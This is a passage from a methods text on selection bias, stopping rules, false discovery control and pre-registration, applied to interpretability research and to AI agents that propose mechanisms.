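A fixed threshold applies to each candidate separately, so a longer list doesn't increase the bias that the gate adds to any one estimate. But a group often takes only its most striking candidate forward, and a longer list can then bias that candidate's estimate much more, because the top result is partly due to luck and more candidates mean more chances of a lucky result.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out the size of this error. Suppose the candidates' true effects follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and each measurement has a standard error e. On average, the best of K measured effects overstates the winner's true effect by

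κ(K) × e²/√(s² + e²),

where κ(K) is the average of the largest of K draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.03 for four candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100.

In the running example, three seeds give a standard error of 2.1 points. If none of the circuits has any effect, the largest of the 16 measured losses will still average 3.7 points, the same size as the effect the team planned for. The table instead assumes that true effects average zero and have a standard deviation of 1.8 points.

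| Candidates | Winner's measured effect | Winner's true effect | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 4.9 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 3.9 |

Choosing from a longer list is therefore worthwhile because it produces a better circuit, but it also produces a worse estimate. Even if the group trains seven more models for the winner and averages all ten, the estimate for the best of 16 is still 0.8 points too high.

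### Loops that keep whatever scores better

Hu and Tang measured this error in AI systems that try to improve themselves. These systems choose among prompts rather than mechanisms, but they make the same kind of choice repeatedly. A language model receives a short task instruction and four examples of its failures, and writes four new versions of the instruction. The system scores each version on a small selection set of test items, keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction, then repeats the process, usually with the same items. Hu and Tang call this greedy acceptance.

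In the pre-registered part of the study, Hu and Tang ran loops on Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The tasks were sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' queries and solving school mathematics problems. The selection set had 16, 64 or 256 items, and they ran each combination with eight seeds. They also scored the instructions on 600 items that the loop did not use.

With 16 selection items, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on the selection set than on the unseen items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On the banking task, the loops with 16 items showed a gain of 12.5 points, but their real accuracy fell by 0.6 points. A larger selection set also led to better instructions for sorting questions by type, but not for mathematics. On the sorting task, the smaller model's real gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points.

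Hu and Tang also tried three stricter rules for accepting a new instruction. One required a significant difference at the 5 per cent level. Another chose the best version on half of the items and kept it only if it also won on the other half. The third used a pilot study to estimate how good new versions usually are, and shrank each measured gain accordingly. None beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. The significance test lost 7 to 12 points of real improvement in sorting questions by type, and the other two rules ended 1.6 and 2.1 points behind greedy acceptance on average, with standard errors of just over a point.

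This may be because greedy acceptance becomes stricter by itself. Once an instruction is accepted on a lucky score, the next one has to beat that inflated score on the same items. Hu and Tang suggest this mechanism but did not isolate it. It would not operate in the hundred-candidate programme, where no candidate has to beat another, so the failure of these rules is weak evidence about gates on seeds. The inflated scores are more relevant, because the formula behind them applies to any choice between noisy measurements. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and the current instruction on 64 fresh items removed the average bias in a loop's reported gain. This used about a tenth of the loop's evaluation budget, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

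### Mechanisms that attract replications

Selection continues after a group publishes, because other researchers decide which results are worth repeating. Standard meta-analysis methods assume that the number of studies does not depend on their results. In practice, researchers tend to replicate promising first studies rather than disappointing ones, so a long series usually began with a lucky result. In *Accumulation Bias in meta-analysis*, ter Schure and Grünwald (2019) call the distortion this causes in pooled results accumulation bias. Unlike publication bias, it would exist even if researchers published everything, because the missing studies were never run.

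In ter Schure and Grünwald's main example there is no real effect. A significant positive result always leads to another study, and a significant negative one never does. A nonsignificant result leads to another study 10 per cent of the time if it came first in the series, and 2 per cent of the time otherwise. Pooling the studies with an ordinary test at the 5 per cent level gives a false positive rate of 10 per cent for series of two studies, 23 per cent for three and 53 per cent for five. They chose extreme values to make the problem visible. *Accumulation Bias* (ter Schure, 2021) gives an even more extreme version, in which only significant positive results lead to another study and 88 per cent of three-study series produce a false positive instead of 2.5 per cent.

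The same thing can happen to a circuit. Suppose a mechanism appears in 30 per cent of seeds, but the first team happened to see it in three out of three. Because the result was so striking, two other teams each train three more models. On average, the mechanism appears in 30 per cent of the six new models but 53 per cent of all nine. The chance that at least six of the nine show it is 26 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for nine unselected models.

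Leaving out the first team's seeds solves the problem here, since each replication went ahead regardless of what the other found. It would not be enough if the third team had started only because the second succeeded. Correcting the average would not be enough either, because selection also changes the shape of the distribution. Ter Schure and Grünwald recommend likelihood ratios, like those the team in the running example multiplied after each seed. The limit on false declarations then holds even if every decision to replicate depends on earlier results. It covers every mechanism that anyone began to test, including those nobody followed up.

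ter Schure doesn't regard selective replication as bad practice, because it can be an efficient way to set priorities. The hundred-candidate programme supports this view, since its gate is also a rule for replicating only promising results, and it nearly halved the number of runs.

### Limiting the share of wrong declarations

A group that tests many candidates can set its thresholds for the programme as a whole. The strictest approach limits the chance of even one false declaration. With 100 candidates and an overall limit of 5 per cent, the simplest correction limits the chance of a false declaration in each test to 0.05 per cent, which requires at least nine successes in ten seeds. The group would then find, on average, only 7.5 of the 20 common mechanisms.

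The group could instead correct only for the 35 or so candidates that pass the gate, as long as it judges them on the seven later seeds alone. *Analysis of error control in large scale two-stage multiple hypothesis testing* (2017) proves that such a procedure stays within its error limit wherever the gate is set. But a candidate would then have to succeed in all seven seeds, and the group would find only 3.8 common mechanisms. With so few seeds, discarding the first three loses more mechanisms than the lighter correction gains.

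Such strictness makes sense when every false positive wastes someone's time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) tested 24,576 GPT-2 features for a link with the model's mistakes. It used a correction of this type because a person would then read the description of each significant feature.

Limiting the false discovery rate, the average share of declarations that are wrong, is more useful for most programmes. The rate is about 13 per cent in the hundred-candidate programme, and requiring seven successes in ten reduces it to 4 per cent. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) controls this rate by comparing real features with synthetic copies that have no link to the outcome. It reports 129 discoveries at a rate of 10 per cent and suggests researchers can say that at most 10 per cent of them are false. That is slightly too strong, because the method limits the average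 over many uses, and the share of false discoveries in any one list could be higher.

Candidates often arrive over months, so a group can't wait until it has all the results. Zehetmayer, Posch and Koenig (2021), in *Online control of the False Discovery Rate in group-sequential platform trials*, studied this problem in trials that keep adding new treatments. Under their method, the significance level for candidate i is

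βᵢ × (1 + the number of discoveries so far).

The researchers choose the β values in advance so that they add up to the permitted rate, and each success makes the later tests easier. Each treatment also has its own interim look, with its level divided between the two stages. In simulations, adding the looks hardly changed the power. When no treatment worked, stopping early for futility saved about a quarter of the observations.

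The method can be demanding. With a permitted rate of 2.5 per cent and no limit on the number of candidates, the first candidate gets a level of 0.0013, which in the running example would require nine successes in ten seeds. If the group commits to testing at most 1,000 candidates, the level rises to 0.0045 and eight successes are enough. The order of the candidates must also not depend on the data, so a group cannot look at each candidate's first three seeds and then move the best candidates to the front of the queue.

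With e-values, the group can choose freely which candidate gets the next seed. It declares k candidates if at least k of them have e-values of K/(αk) or more, where K is the total number of candidates and α is the permitted false discovery rate. With 100 candidates and a rate of 5 per cent, declaring ten would require each to have an e-value of at least 200. Eight successes in ten seeds give 209 and seven give only 22, so the group would usually declare the candidates with at least eight, which would include about 13 common mechanisms and hardly any uninteresting ones. The false discovery rate would therefore be far below 5 per cent. However, the group can run more seeds for a candidate with seven successes, and two more successes would often be enough to declare it.

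Lin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection*, give a method for dividing a budget of observations among candidates. They score each undeclared candidate by the average growth of its evidence per observation, add random noise that shrinks as the candidate gets more data, and test the highest scorer next. A candidate with weak early results gets fewer seeds but can still recover, whereas a hard gate would drop it. In simulations, the method needed fewer observations than spreading them evenly or always testing the undeclared candidate with the most evidence.

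When candidates are tested on the same models, data on one candidate can reveal something about another's future results. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (2025) shows that the guarantee can fail in this case. For example, the group might measure circuit A on the fourth model, see that the model is unusual, and only then decide whether to measure circuit B on it. The group can avoid this problem by measuring every remaining candidate on a new model before making any decision.

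### When agents supply the candidates

AI agents can now propose mechanisms much faster than people can. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a system of agents that forms hypotheses about how models work, runs the experiments and revises its hypotheses. To measure how varied the hypotheses were, they had it generate 140 in each of four domains, or 560 in total. If a group put that many uninteresting mechanisms through the ten-seed design with its gate, it would declare about 19 of them.

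Wang and colleagues also gave the system the main claims of 16 interpretability papers and asked it to test them without seeing the papers. Human experts scored its use of data, experimental design, execution and analysis at 83 to 92 per cent, about 9 to 13 points higher than the scores for Claude Code, a general coding agent. These scores measure how well the system ran experiments, not how often its new hypotheses are true. One of its discoveries is that a model can pick up unsafe habits from training text that had passed a safety filter. The difference was large, with 49 per cent unsafe answers against 18 per cent in the control, but it rests on only three training runs per condition, the same number as the gate in the running example uses.

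Agreement with published work can also overstate an agent's ability. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to explain the parts of six circuits that human experts had already described. It made 6,382 tool calls and came fairly close to the experts' explanations. But the model did about as well when given a single prompt containing standard experimental results, and it showed signs of having memorised at least one of the circuits. The experts were also not always right. They had labelled one head a previous-token head, but it attended most to the previous word in only 42 per cent of 150 ordinary texts. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, current tools for reading a model's internals have not yet clearly helped such agents.

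*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoided the memory problem by using 84 small circuits built from known programs. The agent identified the general role of 67 to 79 per cent of the components, depending on which language model it used. The stronger models usually formed sensible hypotheses, and most failures came when they tried to test them. When Claude Code worked without a fixed procedure, it intervened on the model in only 15 of 31 cases, and in four it never loaded the model.

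Their agent also has a stopping rule. If a test refutes its hypothesis about a component, it proposes another, up to three times. If each wrong hypothesis had a 5 per cent chance of passing its test, three attempts would raise the chance of accepting a wrong one to 14 per cent. Even if all the attempts fail, the agent keeps its latest hypothesis as a tentative explanation.

Agents' reports often don't give readers enough to catch such errors. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) checked 30 interpretability projects, 20 by agents and ten by people, by rerunning the code. More than 90 per cent had at least one problem with reproducibility, and 80 per cent had an inconsistency between claims, plans and evidence, most often a missing test of statistical significance. One agent concluded that its results strongly supported a circuit that retained −4.2 per cent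 of the model's performance. Newer models probably make fewer coding errors than the ones in these studies. This would not reduce the false positives that come from testing many hypotheses, and might increase them by making each test easier to run.

An agent can also multiply candidates by varying the settings of the analysis, without proposing any new mechanism. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on one model and one task. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and Mahale translated each circuit into a standard statement about where and how widely the model performs the task. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common in the late layers. Mahale also tested whether the circuits performed the same computation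 despite their different connections, as Makou and colleagues had found circuits often do, but their functional agreement was barely above chance.

An agent could run thousands of such combinations and report the most convincing circuit. The group would have chosen the best of thousands of results, even if it had only one hypothesis. To correct for that selection, the group needs a record of every setting the agent tried and every hypothesis it abandoned.

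## Whether the stopping rule changes what the data show

Most corrections for gates and early looks assume that the meaning of a result depends partly on the plan behind it. Some statisticians reject this, especially Bayesians, who give each hypothesis a prior probability and update it as data arrive. In the best-known puzzle, from the Bayesian Savage (1962), a researcher examines 100 fruit flies and finds six with red eyes. The researcher may have planned to examine 100 flies, or to continue until the sixth red-eyed one, which happened to be the hundredth. Savage argued that the flies provide the same evidence about the population either way.

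Frequentists, who judge a method by how often it would go wrong over many repetitions, generally disagree, because the two plans could have produced different data. Even the standard unbiased estimate changes, from 6/100 if the plan was to examine 100 flies to 5/99 if it was to find six with red eyes.

### The same ten models under two plans

Suppose a team trains ten models from different seeds and finds the mechanism in eight of them, with the second failure on the tenth model. The team wants to show that most models learn the mechanism, so its null hypothesis is that half do. If it planned to train ten models, the one-sided p-value is the chance of at least eight successes in ten, which is 56/1,024, or 0.055. If it planned to stop at the second failure, the p-value is the chance of at most one failure in the first nine models, which is 10/512, or 0.020. At the 0.05 level, the result is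 significant under the second plan but not the first.

The likelihood is the probability of the observed result, treated as a function of the unknown share p of seeds that show the mechanism. Eight successes in ten can occur in 45 orders, so the likelihood under the ten-model plan is 45p⁸(1 − p)². If the team stops at the second failure, the last model has to be a failure, which leaves nine possible orders and a likelihood of 9p⁸(1 − p)². The first likelihood is five times the second for every value of p, so under either plan the result is 6.9 times as probable if the share is 80 per cent as if it is 50 per cent.

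The p-values differ because they include the probability of results that never happened, and the two plans allow different results. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) lists independence from such results among the criteria for a measure of evidence. Changing the plan doesn't always change the p-value, though. A test of whether more than 1 per cent of Savage's flies have red eyes gives a p-value of 0.0005 under both plans, because finding the sixth red-eyed fly by the hundredth fly examined is the same event as finding at least six among the first 100.

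### From likelihoods to stopping rules

According to the likelihood principle, all the evidence an experiment provides about an unknown quantity is in its likelihood, and proportional likelihoods provide the same evidence. For most Bayesians this follows from Bayes' theorem. They multiply the prior by the likelihood and rescale the result so the probabilities sum to one, which removes any constant factor. This holds only if the prior does not depend on the stopping rule, and some standard priors do. With the priors Harold Jeffreys recommended, eight successes in ten give a posterior mean success rate of 77 per cent if the team planned to test ten models and 81 per cent if it planned to stop at the second failure.

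Allan Birnbaum's 1962 argument needs no priors. Berger and Wolpert (1988), in *The Likelihood Principle*, present it as a proof from two premises. The conditionality premise is that if a coin toss decides which of two experiments to run, only the experiment that was run matters. For example, a chemist who sends a sample to a laboratory in New York because the coin came up heads should not adjust the result for errors that a laboratory in California might have made. The sufficiency premise is that if a summary of the data captures everything that bears on the unknown quantity, the remaining details are not evidence about it.

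Now suppose the team tosses a coin to choose between its two plans and then gets eight successes in ten. Given that result, the chance that the coin chose the ten-model plan is 45/(45 + 9), or five in six, whatever the value of p. Learning which plan the coin chose therefore provides no information about p, so by the sufficiency premise the result is the same evidence under both plans. By the conditionality premise, the coin toss is irrelevant, so the conclusion also holds for a team that chose its plan without one. The same steps work for any two experiments with proportional likelihoods.

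Berger and Wolpert call sufficiency a cornerstone of classical statistics and consider conditionality the most obvious principle in the subject. Many frequentists still reject the likelihood principle, which Birnbaum derived from these two principles, and Birnbaum himself later came close to rejecting it. The philosopher Deborah Mayo has argued that his proof is unsound.

The stopping rule principle follows from the likelihood principle. The probability of a whole experiment is the product of the probability of each model's result and the probability that the team continued or stopped at each point, given the results so far. If the team decides using only those results, the probabilities of continuing or stopping do not depend on p. They then change the likelihood only by a constant factor, so the reason for stopping does not affect the evidence about p.

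This no longer holds if the decision to stop carries extra information about p. For instance, models that form the circuit might take longer to train. If the team stops after a week, the number of models that have finished is then also evidence about p. Berger and Wolpert would add the training times to the data and could then ignore the stopping rule again.

They also describe a hypothetical scientist who takes stopping rules seriously and brings a statistician 100 observations with a z-score of 2.0. The statistician asks what the scientist would have done if the result had not been significant. The scientist would have collected another 100 observations, so the threshold rises from 1.96 to Pocock's 2.18 and the scientist now has to collect them. With all 200, the z-score is 2.2, but the scientist admits that a renewed grant would have paid for 100 more. The verdict therefore has to wait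 for the funding decision, and the scientist asks for the grant to be refused because the result would then be significant.

### The persistent experimenter

Savage presented his example of the flies at a meeting in 1959. Armitage, who had brought sequential methods into medicine, agreed that likelihoods do not depend on the stopping rule, but he saw this as a flaw in them. *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962) records his objection that if someone deliberately stops once the data are far enough from a hypothesis, then "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that".

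*Blogging the likelihood principle* (Mayo, 2012) compares two researchers. One decides in advance to collect 169 observations and finds an average 1.96 standard errors from zero. The other tests after every observation, planning to stop as soon as the average is that far from zero, and also stops at 169. The likelihoods are proportional, so the two results are equivalent under the stopping rule principle. But if there were no real effect, the second researcher would get a significant result within 169 looks about 40 per cent of the time, and would be certain to get one eventually with unlimited looks. In *Error statistics doesn't blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025), Mayo argues that the p-value has to accumulate over the looks to be a relevant assessment of the conclusion.

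Even George Barnard, who first proposed the stopping rule principle, had doubts about it by 1959. He still thought a stopping rule was irrelevant when researchers compare fully specified hypotheses, but relevant when they ask whether data fit a single hypothesis with no alternative in mind. If someone tested for extrasensory perception until the results reached a significance level of one in ten thousand, Barnard would consider how long that had taken. His doubts surprised Savage, who had thought the principle scandalously wrong when Barnard first told him of it in 1952, but now found it hard to believe that anyone could resist it.

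### How far a prior protects

Armitage asked Savage whether a persistent experimenter could mislead a Bayesian too. Savage answered with an urn that contains either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. An experimenter draws balls with replacement until the likelihood favours the mostly red urn by more than 10 to 1, which requires three more red draws than black. If the urn is mostly black, the chance of ever reaching that lead is 1 in 27. For any such comparison, the chance of being misled is at most 1 in 10, which is the same kind of limit that e-values rely on.

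An experimenter reasons to a foregone conclusion if they can be certain in advance that the experiment will make a hypothesis less probable. *When Several Bayesians Agree* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1996) gives conditions under which this is impossible. The basic reason is that a Bayesian's present probability for a hypothesis is the average of the probabilities the experiment might lead to, and an average cannot be higher than every value it averages.

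This argument requires a proper prior, whose probabilities add up to 1. A prior that treats every number from minus infinity to infinity as equally plausible is not proper. Berger and Wolpert show that, with such a prior, an experimenter who keeps collecting data until the 95 per cent interval excludes zero is certain to succeed, even if the true effect is zero.

A proper prior that spreads smoothly over all possible effects does not prevent this either. *A careful look at a commonly cited case of purported Bayesian p-hacking* (2026) examines a case with a bell-shaped prior and concludes that the Bayesian analysis needs no correction. This is because such a prior assigns zero probability to an effect of exactly zero. It limits errors on average over the effects the researcher considered possible, but gives no guarantee for any single value. Savage accepted that an experimenter could almost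 certainly mislead him about the direction of an effect very close to zero, but replied that someone with his prior had been very sure the effect was not that close.

Interpretability researchers usually take seriously the possibility that an effect is exactly zero, so they should give zero its own prior probability. This makes a large difference in Mayo's example. Suppose half of the prior probability is on zero and the rest follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation equal to that of a single observation. An average 1.96 standard errors from zero after 169 observations then favours no effect by about 2 to 1, because most effects drawn from that curve would have produced a much larger z-score by then.

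However, the conclusion depends on how large an effect the researcher expects. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* works through a comparison of two groups of pupils in which p is 0.034. With a wide prior, this result favours no effect once each group has more than about 173 pupils, but with a narrow prior the threshold is about 4,283. The statistician David Cox objected at the 1959 meeting that a prior of this kind partly prejudges the question, because it gives very little probability to tiny but real effects.

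Mistakes can be common even with a separate probability for zero. *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (2026) describes simulations in which John Kruschke flipped a fair coin up to 1,500 times, checking the evidence as he went. When he used the Bayes factor, the ratio of the data's probabilities under the two hypotheses, to decide when to stop, he wrongly rejected fairness in just over 20 per cent of runs. A Bayes factor threshold of 20 would have limited the rate to 5 per cent, but Bayesian theory does not require researchers to choose the threshold for that reason.

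### Five arguments for ignoring the rule

Supporters of the stopping rule principle have also defended it without relying on likelihoods or priors. *Stopping rules as experimental design* (Fletcher, 2019) rebuts five of their arguments, mainly by replacing "stopping rule" with "experimental design" and seeing whether the argument still sounds plausible.

Barnard originally argued that a stopping rule is an intention in the experimenter's head that nobody else can check. Fletcher replies that courts routinely establish intentions, and that scientists routinely write down their designs. A related argument is that researchers can safely lie about their stopping rules, whereas failed replications would expose invented data. Fletcher answers that replications expose bad designs too. Joseph Weber, who reported detecting gravitational waves around 1970, shared his methods and did not falsify data,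 but lost credibility in that field when other groups could not reproduce his results. This reply is weaker than the others, because a failed replication rarely reveals whether a team secretly looked at its data after every seed.

Two of the arguments are practical. The first is that nobody can list everything that might end an experiment. Fletcher replies that researchers can ignore very unlikely interruptions, as physicists ignore very small forces. The second is that data become useless if the stopping rule is lost. Fletcher suggests analysing such data under several plausible rules, and adds that convenience alone is a poor reason to adopt a theory of evidence, since it would be even more convenient to draw whatever conclusion one likes.

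In the fifth argument, Jan Sprenger uses decision theory to show that tests which depend on the stopping rule lead to inconsistent choices. Fletcher traces the inconsistency to using a fixed significance level and shows that a test that ignores the stopping rule can also lead to it.

These rebuttals weaken the case for the principle without showing that it is false, and they don't address Birnbaum's proof. Fletcher (2023), in *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability*, restates Armitage's objection without assuming frequentist statistics. An experiment is unreliable if it has a high chance of supporting a false hypothesis. The stopping rule principle implies that data from a very unreliable experiment can be as strong evidence as the same data from a reliable one. Fletcher thinks committed supporters will have to accept this. Many Bayesians are content to, because they assess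 the data that occurred and not the procedure.

### When the stopped studies are missing

For a gated experiment, it matters more whether the team reports the studies that stopped. If a team stops after three seeds and publishes them, readers have all the data it collected, even though there is less of it. The stopping rule principle does not excuse publishing only the studies that passed, since that removes data because of what they showed. Berger and Wolpert extend their reasoning to some incomplete data, such as the survival times of patients who are still alive when a study ends. But those patients remain in the study's records, while readers have no record of an unpublished study.

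Suppose 46 teams study the same circuit, which appears in 30 per cent of seeds. Each uses the gate from the running example, continuing to ten seeds only if at least two of the first three show the circuit. On average, about ten teams pass and find the circuit in 42 of their 100 models. The other 36 stop at three seeds and find it in about 20 of their 108 models. These figures and the ones below are calculated.

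If every team reports, readers see 62 successes in 208 models, or 30 per cent. A Bayesian can multiply the likelihoods of all 46 studies without correcting for the gate. The combined likelihood is about 38 million times higher for a share of 30 per cent than for a share of 50 per cent.

If only the ten studies that passed are published and a reader treats them as the whole record, the evidence favours 50 per cent over the true 30 per cent by 7 to 1. As more such studies are published, the pooled share stays near 42 per cent and the evidence for 50 per cent keeps growing. A proper prior does not prevent this foregone conclusion, because the reader is using the wrong likelihood.

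For studies that readers see only if they pass, the right likelihood is the ordinary one divided by the chance of passing, which is

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

This chance is 21.6 per cent if the share is 30 per cent, and 50 per cent if it is 50 per cent. With the correction, the ten published studies favour a share of 30 per cent over 50 per cent by more than 600 to 1. The reader reaches the right answer, but with far weaker evidence than all 46 studies would have provided.

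The table applies the same correction to a single study that reached ten seeds. The p-value tests the hypothesis that the mechanism appears in 30 per cent of seeds, which would make it uninteresting. The likelihood ratio compares that hypothesis with one in which the mechanism is common, appearing in 80 per cent of seeds.

| Successes in ten | Studies reported | p-value | Likelihood ratio for a common mechanism |
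|---|---|---|---|
| Six | All | 3.3% | 2.4 |
| Six | Only those that passed | 15.4% | 0.58 |
| Seven | All | 0.9% | 22 |
| Seven | Only those that passed | 4.1% | 5.4 |

With six successes, the correction lowers the ratio from 2.4, which mildly favours a common mechanism, to 0.58, which mildly favours an uninteresting one. The share that best fits the data falls from 60 to 53 per cent.

The right ratio for a single study depends on where the prior came from. In the first programme, 20 of the 100 candidates were common. A Bayesian who starts from that 20 per cent should use the ratio of 2.4 even if the group hides every study that stopped. They will conclude that a mechanism with six successes has a 37 per cent chance of being common. The hidden studies concern other mechanisms, so they are not evidence about this one. For the same reason, shrinkage could correct for a gate without using its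 position. The case of the 46 teams is different because their hidden studies concern the same circuit.

A Bayesian might instead take the prior from the studies that reached ten seeds, in which about half of the mechanisms are common. The gate has already raised this prior, so the right ratio is 0.58, and the answer is again 37 per cent. Using the ratio of 2.4 with this prior counts the first three seeds twice and gives 71 per cent. This mistake is easy to make in interpretability, where researchers know the published circuits much better than the abandoned ones.

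### What each side should ask for

A frequentist reading a gated study should ask when the team looked at the data, what would have made it stop, and what it would have done after other results. Without that information, the p-value has no definite value. A Bayesian does not need the stopping rule if the team reports every seed and had no other information about the mechanism when it decided to stop. But the Bayesian should ask where the prior came from and whether there are unpublished studies of the same circuit. If there are, and their results are unavailable, the Bayesian needs to know the gate to calculate the chance of passing it. A frequentist in the same situation should use the error rate among studies that pass.

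Even with full reporting, a frequentist and a Bayesian would disagree about the case of eight successes in ten. The frequentist would want to know whether the team had planned to stop at the second failure, which the Bayesian would consider irrelevant. They would also disagree about the team that finishes with a p-value of 0.04 but can't claim a result under Pocock's boundary, because the Bayesian would ignore the early look.

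The dispute matters much less for a gate that can only stop a study for futility. With six successes, ignoring the gate raises the p-value from 3.3 to 4.7 per cent, whereas hiding the stopped studies raises it to 15.4 per cent.

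## Registering the gates and checking a study that used them

Readers of any statistical school may need to know where a gate was and whether other studies of the same circuit stopped there. Finished papers often omit both. A pre-registration is a dated record of hypotheses, gates and analyses, made before the data they govern exist. Readers can use it to find out where the gate was, but it helps with the stopped studies only if the team also promises to report them and then does so.

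### What a registration has to fix

An ordinary registration specifies a hypothesis, a sample size and a test. A gated study's registration also needs to specify the decisions that each gate adds, because the team would otherwise make them after seeing some of its results.

The team should first name the unit of replication, since "three seeds" can mean three trained models or three analyses of one model. It should then list the seeds in order. A team that registers only "ten seeds" could train fifteen and report the ten it likes best. Liu and Tan (2026), in *TypedCSIP*, a study of software that finds conflicts between Chinese laws, removed even the choice of seeds. They fed part of an earlier registration's digital fingerprint into a random number generator, which produced 18 seeds and 12 reserves, and any reader can regenerate the same list. They also planned to retry a seed up to twice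 if the hardware failed, but to move to the next reserve if the training itself failed.

Method settings should be registered too. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) examines models that search workplace logs for signs of misconduct. To test whether certain internal features matter, Angdembay removed them and compared the result with a control edit, which was as similar as possible to the removal but left the features intact. Similarity can reasonably be measured in several ways, and the control depends on which measure is used. In 33 of 34 runs, moving at most 18 per cent of the way from one standard measure towards another was predicted to erase the difference between removal and control. In practice, a move of that size removed at least 58 per cent of the difference or reversed it. Angdembay therefore recommends fixing the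 measure in advance, and had declared all but two of the runs before computing any outcome.

The team also has to register when it will look at the results and what it will do after each possible result. It should specify whether the gate seeds count towards the final test and estimate, which estimator it will use, and where it will report a stopped study.

Finally, someone outside the team should be able to confirm the registration date. Liu and Tan used the Open Science Framework, a public archive that timestamps each registration and saves any revision as a new record. Many machine learning teams instead commit a file to their own code repository or publish its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. A hash can show that the file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash, but not when they recorded it, so a hash in a log that only the team controls is weaker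 evidence than one held by an archive.

### A registration for the ten-seed study

The running example, with its gate after three seeds, could use the following registration.

| Item | What the team registers |
|---|---|
| Claim | In two-layer transformers trained on this data, a previous-token head and an induction head together copy repeated text in more than 30 per cent of training seeds. |
| Unit | One newly trained model. Prompts and random control heads only make each model's result more precise. |
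| Seeds | Training seeds 1 to 10, in that order, with 11 to 15 in reserve. After a hardware failure, the team restarts the same seed. If a model cannot continue repeated text, the team replaces it with the next reserve before removing any heads. |
| Measurement | At step 10,000, the team picks the head in each layer with the highest attention score on a separate set of prompts. It replaces their outputs with average values and measures the loss of accuracy on 1,000 new prompts. It subtracts the average loss for 20 random pairs. |
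| Present or absent | The mechanism is present if the extra loss is at least 5 percentage points. |
| Looks | After seed 3 and after seed 10. Nobody removes heads from a model at any other time. |
| Gate | With two or three successes, the team trains the other seven models. With none or one, it stops. |
| Final test | With six or more successes in ten, the team declares the mechanism. With five or fewer, it does not. |
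| Gate seeds | They count towards both the final test and the estimate. |
| Estimate | The share of seeds that show the mechanism, corrected for the gate, next to the raw count. Six successes in ten become 54 per cent. |
| Stopped study | The team posts all three results, the raw share and its confidence interval within a month. |
| Changes | The team dates and explains each change, and reports the original analysis next to any new one. |

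The claim is limited to 30 per cent because the final test can't support more than that. The checkpoint is at step 10,000 because all 30 of Howe's models had learned to copy by step 7,400. A team with a different architecture or data would need a pilot run to choose its own checkpoint. The team picks heads by their behaviour because heads that behave the same way can have different numbers in different models.

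The error rates calculated earlier apply to this plan, as does the advice to require seven successes instead of six if the team can't commit to posting a stopped study.

The confidence interval for a stopped study will be embarrassingly wide. One success in three seeds, for example, gives a 95 per cent interval from about 1 to 91 per cent. Anyone who later combines studies of the circuit will still need the results from those three models.

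### From medicine to machine learning

Registration became standard in clinical trials and later spread to psychology. Some psychology journals introduced registered reports, for which reviewers judge the plan before any results exist and the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results. Lu traces how machine learning adopted the idea. A workshop at NeurIPS in 2020 and its successor reviewed experimental protocols before the experiments had results. In 2023 Hofman and colleagues proposed a lighter template for prediction studies, in which researchers would write down their question, variables, data, transformations, metrics and baselines before using the test data. Hofman and colleagues acknowledged that the template would not get failed studies published, and suggested registered reports for that purpose.

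Liu and Tan say the practice is still uncommon in research on language processing, and they cite a 2024 study by Qiu and colleagues as a precedent for their own use of the archive.

The best evidence that registration changes results comes from other fields. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later, when registration had become normal. In 2021 Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens found that 96 per cent of 152 ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44 per cent of 71 registered reports.

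Both comparisons were observational. Other things about heart trials changed around 2000, and psychologists may save their riskier hypotheses for registered reports. But the differences are so large that registration very likely contributed to them. It is less clear how much of the effect would carry over to registering in a file in a team's own repository, with no reviewer and no promise of publication.

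### Room for exploration

Critics of registration worry that it discourages exploration. The worry is natural in interpretability, where researchers often understand a circuit only after studying it for weeks. The usual reply is that a team can still explore as much as it likes, but must test what it finds on new data before calling it confirmed.

*When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) studies a language model that passes its input through the same layers up to four times and can save work by stopping early. Pagadala's first registered gate required a new stopping method to save at least 2 percentage points more of the passes than the model's built-in method. The new method saved 2.4 points less, so the study stopped.

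Pagadala then explored the development data and noticed that the result depended on how strictly each method's stopping threshold had to protect accuracy. Under a stricter rule, the new method led by 5.3 points. After seeing this, Pagadala chose the stricter rule for a second study, registered it, and ran the test once on 8,517 questions kept sealed until then. The new method again led by 5.3 points on the three main benchmarks, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.9 to 5.7. Under the original rule, it trailed by 2.2 points on the same questions. The exploratory finding therefore held up, but it was about the choice of rule at least as much as the new method. The paper labels each result as confirmatory, secondary, post hoc or exploratory.

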